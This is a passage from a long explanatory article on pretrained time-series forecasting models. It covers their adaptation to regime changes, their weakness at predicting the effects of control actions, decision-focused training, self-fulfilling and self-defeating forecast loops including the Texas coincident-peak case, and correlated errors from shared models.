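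Copying works well when a familiar regime returns. If the load starts to climb as it did yesterday morning, yesterday's climb is a good forecast. In a new regime, the best match may still come from the old one. Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge that the method assumes a stationary process, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* gives an example in which a wave's swings first grow and then shrink. The last small wave resembles the early ones, which were followed by larger waves, so copying predicts growth while the signal is fading.

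Copying probably does not explain the traffic failure. Chronos-Bolt copies less than the first Chronos, yet its errors during transitions were about the same and its coverage in the Bay Area was lower. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM forecasts of chaotic systems often flattened towards the mean. This flattening fits the traffic results better, although nobody has tested that link directly.

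### How quickly does a zero-shot model adapt?

Pretrained forecasters should arguably handle regime changes better than classical methods. A classical model fitted to last winter's demand keeps the same parameters until someone refits it. A zero-shot model, as Chen and Wang note, has no parameters estimated for the series, so none can become outdated, and it uses every new reading in its next forecast. Once the new regime fills the input window, the input contains no data from the old one.

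The time this takes is the number of readings in the window multiplied by the interval between them.

| Window | Five-minute readings | Hourly readings |
|---|---|---|
| 168 readings (the traffic test) | 14 hours | 7 days |
| 512 readings (the autoscaling example) | 43 hours | 21 days |
| 8,192 readings (Chronos-2's maximum) | 28 days | 341 days |
| 15,360 readings (the maximum in TimesFM-3's software) | 53 days | 640 days |

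A short regime may end long before it fills the forecaster's input window. A two-hour traffic jam, for example, occupies at most 24 of the window's 168 readings. A shorter window fills with data from the new regime sooner but may no longer include the last holiday or cold spell.

A model can adapt earlier if it gives recent readings more weight. In *Foundation or Formula?*, some simulated series jumped by ten times the size of the random noise, 70% of the way through the history. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in all the study's main scenarios, including these. A history with only its last 30% from the new regime was therefore enough for a competitive forecast, at least after a very obvious jump and for 12 steps ahead.

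Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most pretrained forecasters, on sequences in which a linear rule changed partway through. Error jumped at the change in every version, and the networks recovered more slowly when they were not given the exact change point. Even without it, they came close to the best possible strategy for an unknown change point. However, they had been trained on this kind of change, and a general-purpose forecaster may not have been. When Dudley and colleagues marked the change point for a pretrained forecaster, its forecasts of infectious disease and financial volatility improved without retraining, which suggests that without the marker the model still gave some weight to the old regime.

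A pretrained forecaster's advantage over classical methods also depends on how often those methods are refitted. Dai and colleagues point out that fitting a small linear model to a few hundred recent readings often takes only milliseconds, so software can refit it for every forecast. Developers can also update a pretrained model's weights during use, but *SWIFT* (2026) notes that this adaptation has to wait for new observations.

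Dai and colleagues propose measuring adaptation directly by "Time-to-Recovery", the number of steps after a break until the error first returns to its earlier average. One lucky forecast can end that count too soon, so a practical version would require the error to stay low. The measure still suits automated systems, because a longer delay affects more decisions. An autoscaler that takes three hours to adapt makes 36 decisions in that time using forecasts still distorted by the old regime.

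## Why can an accurate forecaster be a bad guide to action?

A forecaster that has fully adapted to the current regime can still mislead the software that acts on its forecasts. Forecasting requires observational prediction, which estimates what will happen if the usual policy continues. But control requires interventional prediction, which estimates what would happen if a controller took a particular action, including one the usual policy would never have taken. For example, a model using a house's records may correctly predict that the living room will be at 20 °C tomorrow morning but be unable to predict how cold it would get with the heating turned down.

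Standard benchmarks test only observational prediction, because they compare forecasts with outcomes that followed the actions actually taken. Models that accept covariates still make it easy to ask interventional questions. A user can enter a planned control setting, run the forecast, then change the setting and run it again. The difference between the two forecasts may not be the effect of the change, even though it looks like it.

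### Choosing an action by forecasting its results

Model predictive control (MPC) relies on such what-if forecasts for every decision. Amria, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Time-series Foundation Models for Predictive Control*, a study from the University of Freiburg and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, used it to run simulated heat pumps. The controller sets the temperature of the water that the pump supplies to the heating system, and repeats these steps every 15 minutes:

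1. **Propose.** The software generates possible plans for the supply temperature over the next 24 hours.
2. **Forecast.** The model predicts the room temperature under each plan, using recent measurements and the weather forecast.
3. **Choose.** The software ranks the plans by discomfort and then by energy use. It refines the best ones and tests about 95 plans in all.
4. **Act.** It applies only the first 15 minutes of the winning plan.
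5. **Repeat.** The new measurements join the context window, and planning starts again.

If the model predicts the same room temperature under every plan, all plans look equally comfortable, so the controller picks the cheapest one, which is to turn the heating down. This is a bad choice even if the forecast for the usual plan was perfect.

### Why routine records hide the effect of heating

In a hypothetical house, each kilowatt of heating keeps the rooms 5 °C warmer than the air outside. A thermostat holds the rooms at 20 °C.

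| Outdoors | Heating | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 2 kW | 20 °C |
| 0 °C | 4 kW | 20 °C |
| −10 °C | 6 kW | 20 °C |

In this record, heating triples while the indoor temperature stays at 20 °C. A model that ignores heating and always predicts 20 °C therefore has no error on the record. It would also predict 20 °C for a day when it is 0 °C outside and the heating supplies only 2 kW, but the house would cool to 10 °C.

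Adding the outdoor temperature as a covariate does not solve the problem. The rules "indoors = outdoors + 5 × heating" and "indoors = 20" both fit the record perfectly, because heating always changes in step with the weather. Telling them apart requires excitation, which means deliberately varying the heating independently of the weather. If the owner runs 3 kW on a day when it is 0 °C outside and the rooms settle at 15 °C, the result fits only the first rule.

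An imperfect thermostat can reverse the apparent effect of heating on room temperature. Suppose it supplies 3.9 kW when it is 0 °C outside and 5.8 kW when it is −10 °C, and the rooms fall to 19.5 °C and 19 °C respectively. The rooms are then colder when the heating is higher, and a model that treats this association as an effect predicts that heating cools the house.

*ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) reports a sign error of this kind in a conventional physical model fitted to operating data. In simulations of cooling in Phoenix, the model had the largest forecasting error and predicted the right direction of the effect at only 1% of time steps. For heating in Chicago, it had the smallest forecasting error and got the direction right 93% of the time. Wang presents the Phoenix result as a failure of the most accurate forecaster, but that accuracy came from Chicago. A pretrained forecaster with control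 and weather covariates got the direction right 78% of the time in Chicago and 68% in Phoenix.

### The heat-pump experiment

Amria and colleagues tested pretrained forecasters with matched probes, which are simulated futures with the same house, starting state and weather but different control plans. Each of the 240 cases had seven probes. One followed the routine controller's plan, four shifted that plan up or down by 2 or 6 kelvin (K; a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C), and two added or subtracted an irregular stepped signal of 6 K. Because the simulator ran every plan, the researchers knew the true effect of each change.

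They summarized the results as response gain. At each time step, they subtracted the average over the seven probes from each simulated temperature, which gives the true deviation Δy, and did the same with the forecasts to get Δŷ. Then

response gain = Σ(Δŷ × Δy) / Σ(Δy)²

with the sums running over all cases, probes and time steps. A gain of 1 means that the predicted effects have the right size on average, and a gain of 0 means that they bear no relation to the true ones.

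Suppose three plans would lead to 20, 21 and 22 °C, and the model predicts 20.9, 21.0 and 21.1 °C. The true deviations from the mean are −1, 0 and 1, and the predicted ones are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the gain is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The model predicts the middle plan's temperature exactly, but only a tenth of the effect of switching to another plan. Forecasts of 23, 24 and 25 °C would have a gain of 1, although each is 3 °C too high. A controller therefore needs both a gain near 1 and a small error.

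With 21 days of routine operation in its context window, Chronos-2 closely matched the observed room temperature. When the researchers shifted the supply temperature by 6 K, its forecast barely changed. A linear model fitted to the same 21 days recovered a substantial part of the effect, so the routine data contained some information about it. But the linear model had an advantage because its form is close to the simulator's equations.

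The researchers then changed the history, the amount of it and the model's training:

- **Excitation.** They replaced routine control in the history with a supply temperature that jumped between random levels, holding each for one to six hours. Chronos-2's gain rose with the size of the jumps and approached 1 with the largest setting, 24 K, and 21 days of history. Such swings waste energy and make a house uncomfortable. They also increased the error of the forecast for the routine plan.
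- **Longer context.** Without excitation, more history improved the routine forecast but not the gain.
- **Moving averages.** Adding averages of the supply temperature over 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours let Chronos-2 reach the same gain with less history.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on 131 other houses helped most when the context was short, and excited training data helped more than routine data. Combined with the moving averages, it produced a substantial gain from one day of routine history. But the gain stayed well below 1 without excitation, and more routine history did not raise it.

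The linear model had the higher gain in most comparisons where it had enough history to fit. Zero-shot Chronos-2 matched it only with the strongest excitation and the longest context.

### What happened when the models controlled the heating?

Amria and colleagues next let each model control 17 simulated houses for two days. Their score, where lower is better, is energy use in kilowatt-hours plus ten times a discomfort measure that grows with the square of each departure from the comfort range. The Chronos-2 scores below combine the linear model's score with the reported average differences.

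| History at the start | Linear model | Zero-shot Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 with fine-tuning and moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, routine | 365 | 224 | 141 |
| 5 days, routine | 179 | 318 | 146 |
| 2 days, excited | 500 | 209 | 138 |
| 5 days, excited | 162 | 226 | 146 |

Zero-shot Chronos-2 did far better than the linear model with two days of history but clearly worse with five. Two days are too few to fit the linear model reliably, so a pretrained forecaster is most useful in a new building with almost no records. The fine-tuned version did best in every row, although its lead with five days of history was only about two standard errors.

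Chronos-2 performed well with a routine two-day history, which is surprising given its low response gain on such data. Amria and colleagues suggest that the planner's own varied actions entered the context window and supplied excitation, but they did not test this. The software also kept the supply temperature within 5 K of the reference controller's range, which limited the harm a bad plan could do. The researchers caution that their results do not establish a direct link between response gain and closed-loop performance.

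### Effects that are too small, and effects that do not exist

A pretrained forecaster can underestimate the effect of an action even when its input history shows that action being varied. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) tested three pretrained models on simulated oscillators and other systems whose histories contained randomly varying inputs. Chronos-2 predicted effects that were only 33% to 80% of their true size. On a simple oscillator, its error was 57% of the true effect even with 8,192 past readings, while a classical model fitted to 256 readings had an error of 2%.

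TimesFM-2.5 and another pretrained model, TabPFN-TS, predicted almost no effect. Their default interfaces mainly link each forecast value to the covariate at the same time step, so they cannot represent an input that acts with a delay. When Won supplied 32 delayed copies of the input, TimesFM-2.5's predicted effects grew to 81–108% of the true size, but their timing and shape remained poor.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on synthetic systems raised its predicted effects to between 83% and 96% of their true size. It also made the model worse at general forecasting, raising its median MASE on a set of ordinary hourly series from 0.69 to 0.89.

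Won also found evidence that forecasting accuracy can be a useful guide. Across models and systems, lower forecasting error usually went with lower error in the predicted effects (a rank correlation of 0.92). The inputs drove most of the movement in these systems, so a model could hardly forecast well without capturing their influence. In a building, however, weather and stored heat explain much of the temperature, so a model can forecast well while ignoring the heating.

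A model can also predict effects that do not exist. If a shop raises its prices every December, when demand peaks, its records show high prices alongside high sales. A model may then predict that another price rise would increase sales. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested for this error with artificial series in which a hidden cause moved both the control and the outcome, while the control itself had no effect. For each unit of increase in the control, the models predicted these increases in the outcome:

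| Model | Predicted effect (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | 0.44 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.47 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.48 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 0.72 |

When the control varied at random in the history, the same models correctly predicted no effect. An ordinary regression made nearly the same error as most of them (0.42), so much of the error was unavoidable while the cause was hidden. When Bai supplied the cause as a covariate, including its future values, the regression's error disappeared. Chronos-2's error fell by about two thirds and TiRex-2's by one third, while TabPFN-TS's barely changed.

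On series where the control had an effect, further training reduced Chronos-2's distortion by 52% to 61% and raised its forecasting error by only 1% to 3%. But when given only past values of the cause, the retrained model still predicted an effect of 0.41 where none existed.

### Accurate forecasts, unstable control

*Control Foundation Models Across Changing Block Diagrams* (Okamoto, Hoshino and Inoue, 2026) compares a fine-tuned Chronos-2 with a modified Chronos-2 that also receives a diagram of which signals feed into which. Both were tested on a simulated unstable system, in which a small disturbance grows unless the controller counteracts it. Given the future control inputs, the two models forecast the system's output about equally well, with typical errors of 0.0289 and 0.0290.

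The goal in the closed loop was to bring the output to zero. The output's typical size was 11.05 under the fine-tuned Chronos-2 and 1.27 under the modified model. In the run that Okamoto and colleagues plot, the output kept oscillating widely under the fine-tuned Chronos-2 but settled under a reference controller built with exact knowledge of the system.

The models had learned from records of the reference controller and predicted the next control input directly, and the software applied it, so this was not MPC. The fine-tuned Chronos-2 was already worse at predicting inputs (an error of 1.68, against 0.78 for the modified model), so a test of input prediction would have given some warning, but it would not have identified the best controller. Another version of the modified model had an input error of only 0.19, yet the output under its control was 7.81, six times as large as under the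 version with an error of 0.78. Tests on stored records cannot show how a model performs on a history produced by its own actions.

The evidence comes from one simulated system with no limit on the control input, and the researchers chose which settings to report after seeing the test results. They also point out that instance normalization, which rescales each series, hides how strongly a controller responds. If one controller applies two units of input for each unit of output and another applies ten, the rescaled series look identical. The researchers removed the rescaling from both trained models, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it could affect a standard Chronos-2.

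### Why do errors of the same size have different costs?

A model that estimates the effects of actions fairly well can still rank plans in the wrong order. *ActTime* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models trained on simulations of a building's battery, traffic signals, a greenhouse and a warehouse. None was an off-the-shelf pretrained forecaster. In 17.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the better forecasts was worse at predicting effects. In 28.4%, the model that predicted effects better was worse at ranking plans.

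An accurate forecaster can be a bad guide to action partly because accuracy measures leave out the costs of decisions. Suppose an online service needs 44 servers in each of four hours. An unneeded server costs $1 an hour, and a missing one costs $10 in failed requests. The service rents exactly the number of servers forecast.

| Forecast | Servers rented each hour | MAE (servers) | Cost of errors |
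|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 46, 46, 46, 46 | 2 | $8 |
| Alternating | 46, 42, 46, 42 | 2 | $44 |
| Always low | 42, 42, 42, 42 | 2 | $80 |

All three forecasts have the same mean absolute error (MAE), but the last costs ten times as much as the first. Allocating memory to virtual machines poses a similar problem, since too much wastes money and too little can crash a program.

The policy can correct for this asymmetry without changing the model. Renting one more server is worthwhile if the chance of needing it times $10 exceeds the chance of not needing it times $1, which is true when the chance of needing it is above 1 in 11. The service should therefore rent enough servers for about the 91st percentile of demand. If a missing server cost $100, the service would need to rent enough for the 99th percentile, which many pretrained forecasters do not produce. The correction also fails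 if the quantiles are wrong, as they often are when the pattern of demand changes.

### Training a model on the cost of its decisions

One quantile is not enough when decisions at different hours depend on each other. A battery that discharges at noon has less energy left for the evening, so a change in the forecast for one hour can alter the whole day's schedule. *Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026) notes that forecast errors of similar size can therefore lead to different battery schedules and costs. Decision-focused training addresses this by adjusting a model to reduce the cost of decisions based on its forecasts, rather than the forecast error.

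In *Decision-Focused Fine-Tuning of Time Series Foundation Models for Dispatchable Feeder Optimization*, Beichter, Friederich and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the pretrained forecaster Moirai. They used data from 200 Australian homes with solar panels and simulated a battery in each. Every day, Moirai forecast each home's electricity use minus its solar generation, and an optimizer used the forecast to schedule the next day's exchange with the grid. The battery then absorbed as much of the forecast error as it could, and the home paid a heavy penalty for any remaining deviation from the schedule.

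Training requires a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the cost, but the optimizer does not provide one. The researchers therefore trained small neural networks to approximate the cost and used those networks' gradients to train weights added to Moirai, which made up less than 0.7% of the total.

| Forecast | MAE | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 kW | €4.18 |
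| Moirai, decision-focused training | 0.46 kW | €12.75 |
| Moirai, trained to reduce squared error | 0.38 kW | €14.08 |
| Moirai, zero-shot | 0.42 kW | €15.99 |
| Values from 48 hours earlier | 0.45 kW | €16.77 |
| Moirai, trained to reduce absolute error | 0.36 kW | €17.53 |

The version with the lowest MAE led to higher costs than repeating the values from two days earlier. Beichter and colleagues suggest that this version made occasional large errors that the battery could not absorb. Part of the penalty grows with the square of the deviation, so that part is four times as large for a single deviation of 4 kWh as for four deviations of 1 kWh.

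Decision-focused training cut the zero-shot cost by 20%, closing about 27% of the gap to a perfect forecast. The saving depends on the penalty, which the researchers deliberately set high. It is also an average, so the method may have done worse in some homes. An operator might have to retrain the model if the tariff changes. *DFF*, a paper on a related method, warns that with limited data this kind of training can make predictions less physically meaningful.

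The battery problem also avoids the difficulty of interventional prediction, because charging a battery does not change how much electricity the household uses or how much the sun shines. An accurate observational forecast, weighted for cost, is therefore enough to control the battery. Controlling the heat pump requires interventional prediction, because its supply temperature changes the room temperature being forecast.

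## What happens when acting on a forecast changes the outcome?

Many actions based on a forecast change the quantity that the model forecast. If drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a jam, the road may stay clear. Traders who buy a share because a model predicts a rise push its price up. Charging a battery, by contrast, does not change how much electricity a household uses, so a forecast of that use can still come true.

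Acting on a forecast can make the predicted outcome less likely (a self-defeating forecast) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so staff arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The first forecast then looks wrong, though the patient might have been readmitted without the follow-up care, and the second looks right, though the patient might have survived with treatment.

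The evidence on this kind of feedback comes from theory, models trained for one task, and the Texas power grid. It explains how the feedback arises but does not show how often a pretrained forecaster would cause it.

### A loop with one equation

Suppose an electricity retailer forecasts each evening's demand, and its software switches off water heaters and car chargers in proportion to the forecast. With no cuts, demand would be 150 MW (the numbers are invented). For every megawatt forecast, the software cuts half a megawatt. In general,

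outcome = a + b × forecast

where a is 150 and b, the feedback coefficient, is −0.5. A negative b makes the forecast self-defeating, and a positive b makes it self-fulfilling. Each new forecast simply repeats the last outcome.

A second retailer's demand would be 220 MW without cuts, and its software cuts 1.2 MW for every megawatt of forecast demand. Both retailers start with a forecast of 110 MW.

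| Evening | Demand with a = 150, b = −0.5 | Demand with a = 220, b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 MW | 88 MW |
| 2 | 102.5 MW | 114.4 MW |
| 3 | 98.8 MW | 82.7 MW |
| 4 | 100.6 MW | 120.7 MW |

The first loop settles at 100 MW, while the second swings ever more widely around the same value. To see why, call the settled value F. A forecast of F must produce an outcome of F, so F = a + bF, which gives F = a / (1 − b). Subtracting this equation from the one for the outcome gives

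outcome − F = b × (forecast − F)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from F by b, so after n rounds it is bⁿ times the original. It shrinks to zero only if b lies between −1 and 1. If b is −1, the outcome keeps swinging from one side of F to the other by the same amount. If b is above 1, the outcome moves further from F each time without changing sides.

Real systems have limits, so the swings cannot grow forever. If the second retailer's demand had to stay between 80 and 120 MW, it would end up alternating between those two values from one evening to the next.

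### Does retraining help?

When a model's errors grow, operators often retrain it on recent data. If acting on the model's forecasts helped change those data, the retrained model will change them again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this repeated retraining converges.

Their central concept is the distribution map, D(θ). It gives the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training assumes that this distribution is the same for every model. Once it varies, "the best model" can mean two different things:

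- A model is **performatively stable** if it has the smallest possible error on the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would return the same model.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if its error on the data it produces is smaller than the error any other model would have on the data that *that* model produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable and an optimal choice with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model forecasts 0.5 + θ. The stable choice is θ = 0.25, which forecasts 75% and produces heads 75% of the time. The optimal choice is θ = 0.33, which forecasts 83% but produces heads only 77% of the time. Its mean squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.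 A model can reduce its error by influencing the outcome, whether or not anyone wants that outcome.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three constants have these meanings:

- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance is the average amount by which values must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
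- **β (smoothness)** limits how much the slope of the training penalty can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum upward curvature of the penalty. The larger it is, the more sharply the penalty identifies one best model.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The retailer's loop is a special case in which the model is a single number and the penalty is squared error. There, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition again requires b to lie between −1 and 1.

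Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is dropped. In one example, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. Many control policies have such a threshold, such as cutting demand only when the forecast exceeds a limit. Near the threshold, a tiny change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome, so no finite ε describes the system.

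A later survey, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to cases where several models retrain at once or where users lose trust after bad forecasts. Convergence still requires that the data change smoothly, and not too much, when the model changes.

### Responses that take time

The original theory assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data. In a time series, people respond after a delay, and their response affects many later readings. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the distribution depend on both the model and time, D(θ, t), and calls the resulting problem PeTS.

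The paper's example is COVID-19. A forecast of many deaths leads to restrictions, people travel less, and deaths fall some weeks later. The proposed method first finds the delay at which past mobility best matches deaths. A small network then forecasts mobility, and a second network uses that forecast to predict deaths.

The researchers tested the method with five types of neural network, none of them a pretrained forecaster, on weekly COVID-19 deaths and on traffic up to two hours ahead. Compared with standard training, it reduced the error by an average of 37.1% for deaths and 12.8% for traffic. They also tested RevIN, a form of instance normalization, which pretrained forecasters use too. Adding RevIN increased the mean absolute error in nine of ten comparisons with standard training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that RevIN suppresses changes in trend.

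These results support forecasting people's response before forecasting the outcome, but they are weak evidence about how forecasts change outcomes. The data were historical, and nobody acted on the tested models' forecasts. Mobility data may improve a forecast of deaths simply because mobility changes before deaths do, even if no forecast influenced it.

### Why a frozen forecaster is not exempt

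Although this problem is described in terms of retraining, it can also affect a pretrained forecaster whose weights stay fixed during use, as they normally do. The retailer's forecasting rule never changed either, but the change in its input was enough to make the second loop diverge. A pretrained forecaster's input changes too, as its context window gradually fills with outcomes that its own forecasts helped to cause. In the autoscaling example, the window covers 43 hours, so within two days every reading in it comes from a period when the software was choosing the number of servers.

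How the forecaster uses its window determines which loops are stable. The ranges below come from the linear equation and have not been measured on a pretrained forecaster.

| Forecasting rule | Values of b for which the loop settles |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last outcome | −1 to 1 |
| Average the last two outcomes | −2 to 1 |
| Extend the last change by one more step | −1/3 to 1 |

Averaging would stabilize the second retailer's loop, where b is −1.2. Extending the latest change would destabilize the first retailer's loop. Starting from outcomes of 100 and 102 MW, its demand would go to 98, 103, 96 and then 105.5 MW.

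Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured a bias towards the historical mean in pretrained forecasters, which would dampen a self-defeating loop. These forecasters can also copy earlier values, a behaviour called context parroting. A model that copies the previous day has the same stable range as one that repeats the last outcome. But when the loop diverges, its errors grow once a day rather than at every step, so an engineer might need several days to notice.

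Self-fulfilling loops can fail without swings. Suppose the autoscaling service again rents servers for the median forecast and counts only completed requests. The load is steady at 4,600 requests per second, but a brief fault lowers the forecast to 4,200, so the service rents 42 servers and the meter records 4,200. If the model repeats this value, its measured error is zero while 400 requests per second keep failing. For any forecast below the true load, b is 1, so nothing corrects the mistake. A policy based on the 90th percentile would usually rent some spare servers, so the meter could record the higher load.

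### How the record misleads later users

Even a stable loop leaves a misleading record. The first retailer's data show steady demand of 100 MW, but demand would be 150 MW without the cuts. A planner who reads the record as natural demand might stop the cuts as unnecessary. A forecaster that correctly predicted 150 MW without cuts would also appear to be 50 MW too high every evening.

Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, use the term "AI-shaped trajectories" for data recorded after someone or something has acted on a model's prediction. In one example, a model predicts that a shop will run out of a product, and the software reorders early. The shortage never happens and recorded sales stay flat. Either steady demand or volatile demand absorbed by the extra stock could have produced this record. In another, a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and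 treatment keeps the patient stable, so the prediction looks like a false alarm.

Acting on a forecast can make a model look much less accurate than it is. Suppose a model warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of them. The record shows only ten deteriorations, so the share of correct warnings appears to be 10% instead of 40%. A model retrained on this record would learn that such patients are at low risk and issue fewer warnings, so more patients would go untreated. Xie and colleagues warn that the error can grow with each cycle of retraining. They see the same danger when an AI agent stores outcomes in its memory and reuses them as facts about the world.

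They propose logging every step that connects a forecast to its outcome. For one cycle of the autoscaling example, the log might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and input | 07:00, the latest 512 load readings |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Forecast | 3,800, 4,200 and 4,900 requests per second (10th, 50th and 90th percentiles) |
| Policy | Rent enough servers for the 90th percentile |
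| Action | Start five servers, for a total of 49 |
| Context | No human override, limit of 60 servers |
| Outcome | 4,600 requests per second at 07:10 |

As Xie and colleagues acknowledge, the log would record what the software did, but not what would have happened otherwise. Estimating the effect of an action requires something besides the log: a model of the process, a simulator or deliberate variation in the policy, much as the heat-pump models needed excitation. Their paper sets out an agenda and reports no experiments, and they leave open how simple a practical standard could be. Forecasts, decisions and outcomes are often stored in separate software systems or even held by separate companies.

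Deliberate variation can also reveal whether feedback exists. Ordinary drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, replaced some of a classifier's predictions with a fixed pattern that switched at regular intervals. If cases became more common wherever the pattern made a particular prediction, the predictions were influencing the data. In simulations, the method falsely detected feedback in 0% to 20% of runs that had none. A grid operator could hardly issue arbitrary forecasts to test for feedback, but small variations around the normal forecast might be acceptable.

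### The Texas peak that moved

In the Texas electricity market, acting on a forecast can make it wrong, and large sums are at stake. Under the system in use in 2025, many large customers paid for the transmission network according to their demand in only four 15-minute intervals a year. These "coincident peaks" are the intervals when demand across the whole grid is highest in each month from June to September. The grid operator, ERCOT, identifies each peak only after the month has ended, so customers have to forecast it.

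*Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (Collins, 2026) assesses the system for ERCOT's board. The charge in 2025 was $68.55 per kilowatt, so using one megawatt less during one of the four intervals saved about $17,100. One energy company estimates the saving at $10,000 to $21,000, depending on the local utility.

The response is large enough to change the peak. ERCOT identified 24 days in the summer of 2024 when customers cut at least 2,500 MW in the hour before 5 p.m. They did so mostly because of the transmission charge. The average cut on those days was 3,509 MW and the largest was 4,949 MW. The average is about 4% of the highest of the four peaks in 2025, which was 83,968 MW.

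According to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, operators generally thought that Thursday 27 June 2024 had set the month's peak, and many large customers had cut their demand. They kept cutting in the following days, but nearly all of them stopped on Sunday 30 June because no coincident peak had ever fallen on a Sunday. The official peak came that day at 5:45 p.m. and was 230 MW higher than the one on 27 June.

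ERCOT's list of 24 days includes 27 June but not 30 June. The cuts on 27 June were therefore more than ten times the 230 MW gap between the two days, and without them 30 June would very probably not have set the charge. The official calculation also subtracts the power used to charge batteries, which was more than 500 MW at the expected peak on 27 June but only 63 MW on 30 June. Without this subtraction, 27 June would have remained about 200 MW higher than 30 June.

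Neither Collins nor Grid Status, a data company that sells tools for tracking these peaks, identifies the forecasting models that customers used. The case therefore shows that acting on a forecast can change the outcome, but it doesn't show a pretrained forecaster failing. The feedback would be stronger if more customers acted on the same forecast.

Customers protect themselves against this uncertainty by cutting consumption for longer and on more days. *The response of large industrial energy consumers* (Zarnikau and Thal, 2013) found that large industrial users reduced consumption by up to 4% in likely peak intervals, usually for two to three hours because they did not know which interval would count. In 2024, at most three of the 24 days with large cuts can have set a charge, because the June peak fell on a different day.

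The forecasts can also serve customers well without helping the grid much. The grid is often under most strain in the evening, when solar output has faded but demand is still high. Collins reports that on the same 24 days, the cut averaged only 1,331 MW in the hour when demand minus wind and solar output was highest. Cuts can also raise demand later. In a separate sample of household programmes from 2025, electricity use rose above its estimated normal level after the cuts ended, probably because air conditioners were cooling homes back down.

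The demand record now contains years of these cuts. If a change in the charge led customers to stop cutting on hot weekday afternoons, a forecaster trained on this record would underestimate demand at those times. The Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Proposal for Publication* (July 2026) sets out a charge based on twelve monthly peaks, each measured over 30 minutes. At the 2025 rate, avoiding one megawatt during one peak would save about $5,700 instead of $17,100. Large new customers would also pay for a minimum level of demand even if they cut their use at the peak. Both changes would weaken the incentive to cut on summer afternoons. The twelve-peak rule would also create an incentive to cut in the other eight months, for which the record contains no comparable response.

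## Do users of the same model make the same mistakes at the same time?

Two utilities that give the same pretrained forecaster the same history get the same forecast and make the same mistake. Their histories usually differ, so their errors may be only partly alike. The degree of similarity matters to anyone affected by their combined error, such as a grid operator who has to cover the shortfall when many utilities underestimate demand in the same hour.

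### What is algorithmic monoculture?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock of this kind, which is the usual worry about monoculture.

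In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can draw up its own list or use a more accurate one from a vendor, who supplies the same list to both. If both use the vendor's list, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on it. With its own list, that firm would often find its first choice still available.

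The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must be better on average than the second name on the same list. Second, a firm must do better when its rival chose from a less accurate list. If both conditions hold, some algorithm always exists that is more accurate than the firms' own lists and that each firm gains by using, regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

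This result concerns competition for something scarce, so it might apply to battery operators who all want the cheapest hour, but not to utilities that each forecast their own demand. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It does not settle the question for other models of monoculture.

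*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems that merely share components, such as training data or a pretrained base model. It measured the ratio of how often all systems fail the same person to how often they would if their failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would coincide for 1% of people, so an actual rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio, while sharing a base model for images or text had mixed effects. The study tested classifiers, so it gives no figure for forecasters, but it shows that a shared base model need not produce shared failures.

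### How correlated errors add up

Suppose N utilities have forecast errors that average zero, each with standard deviation σ, and that every pair has error correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

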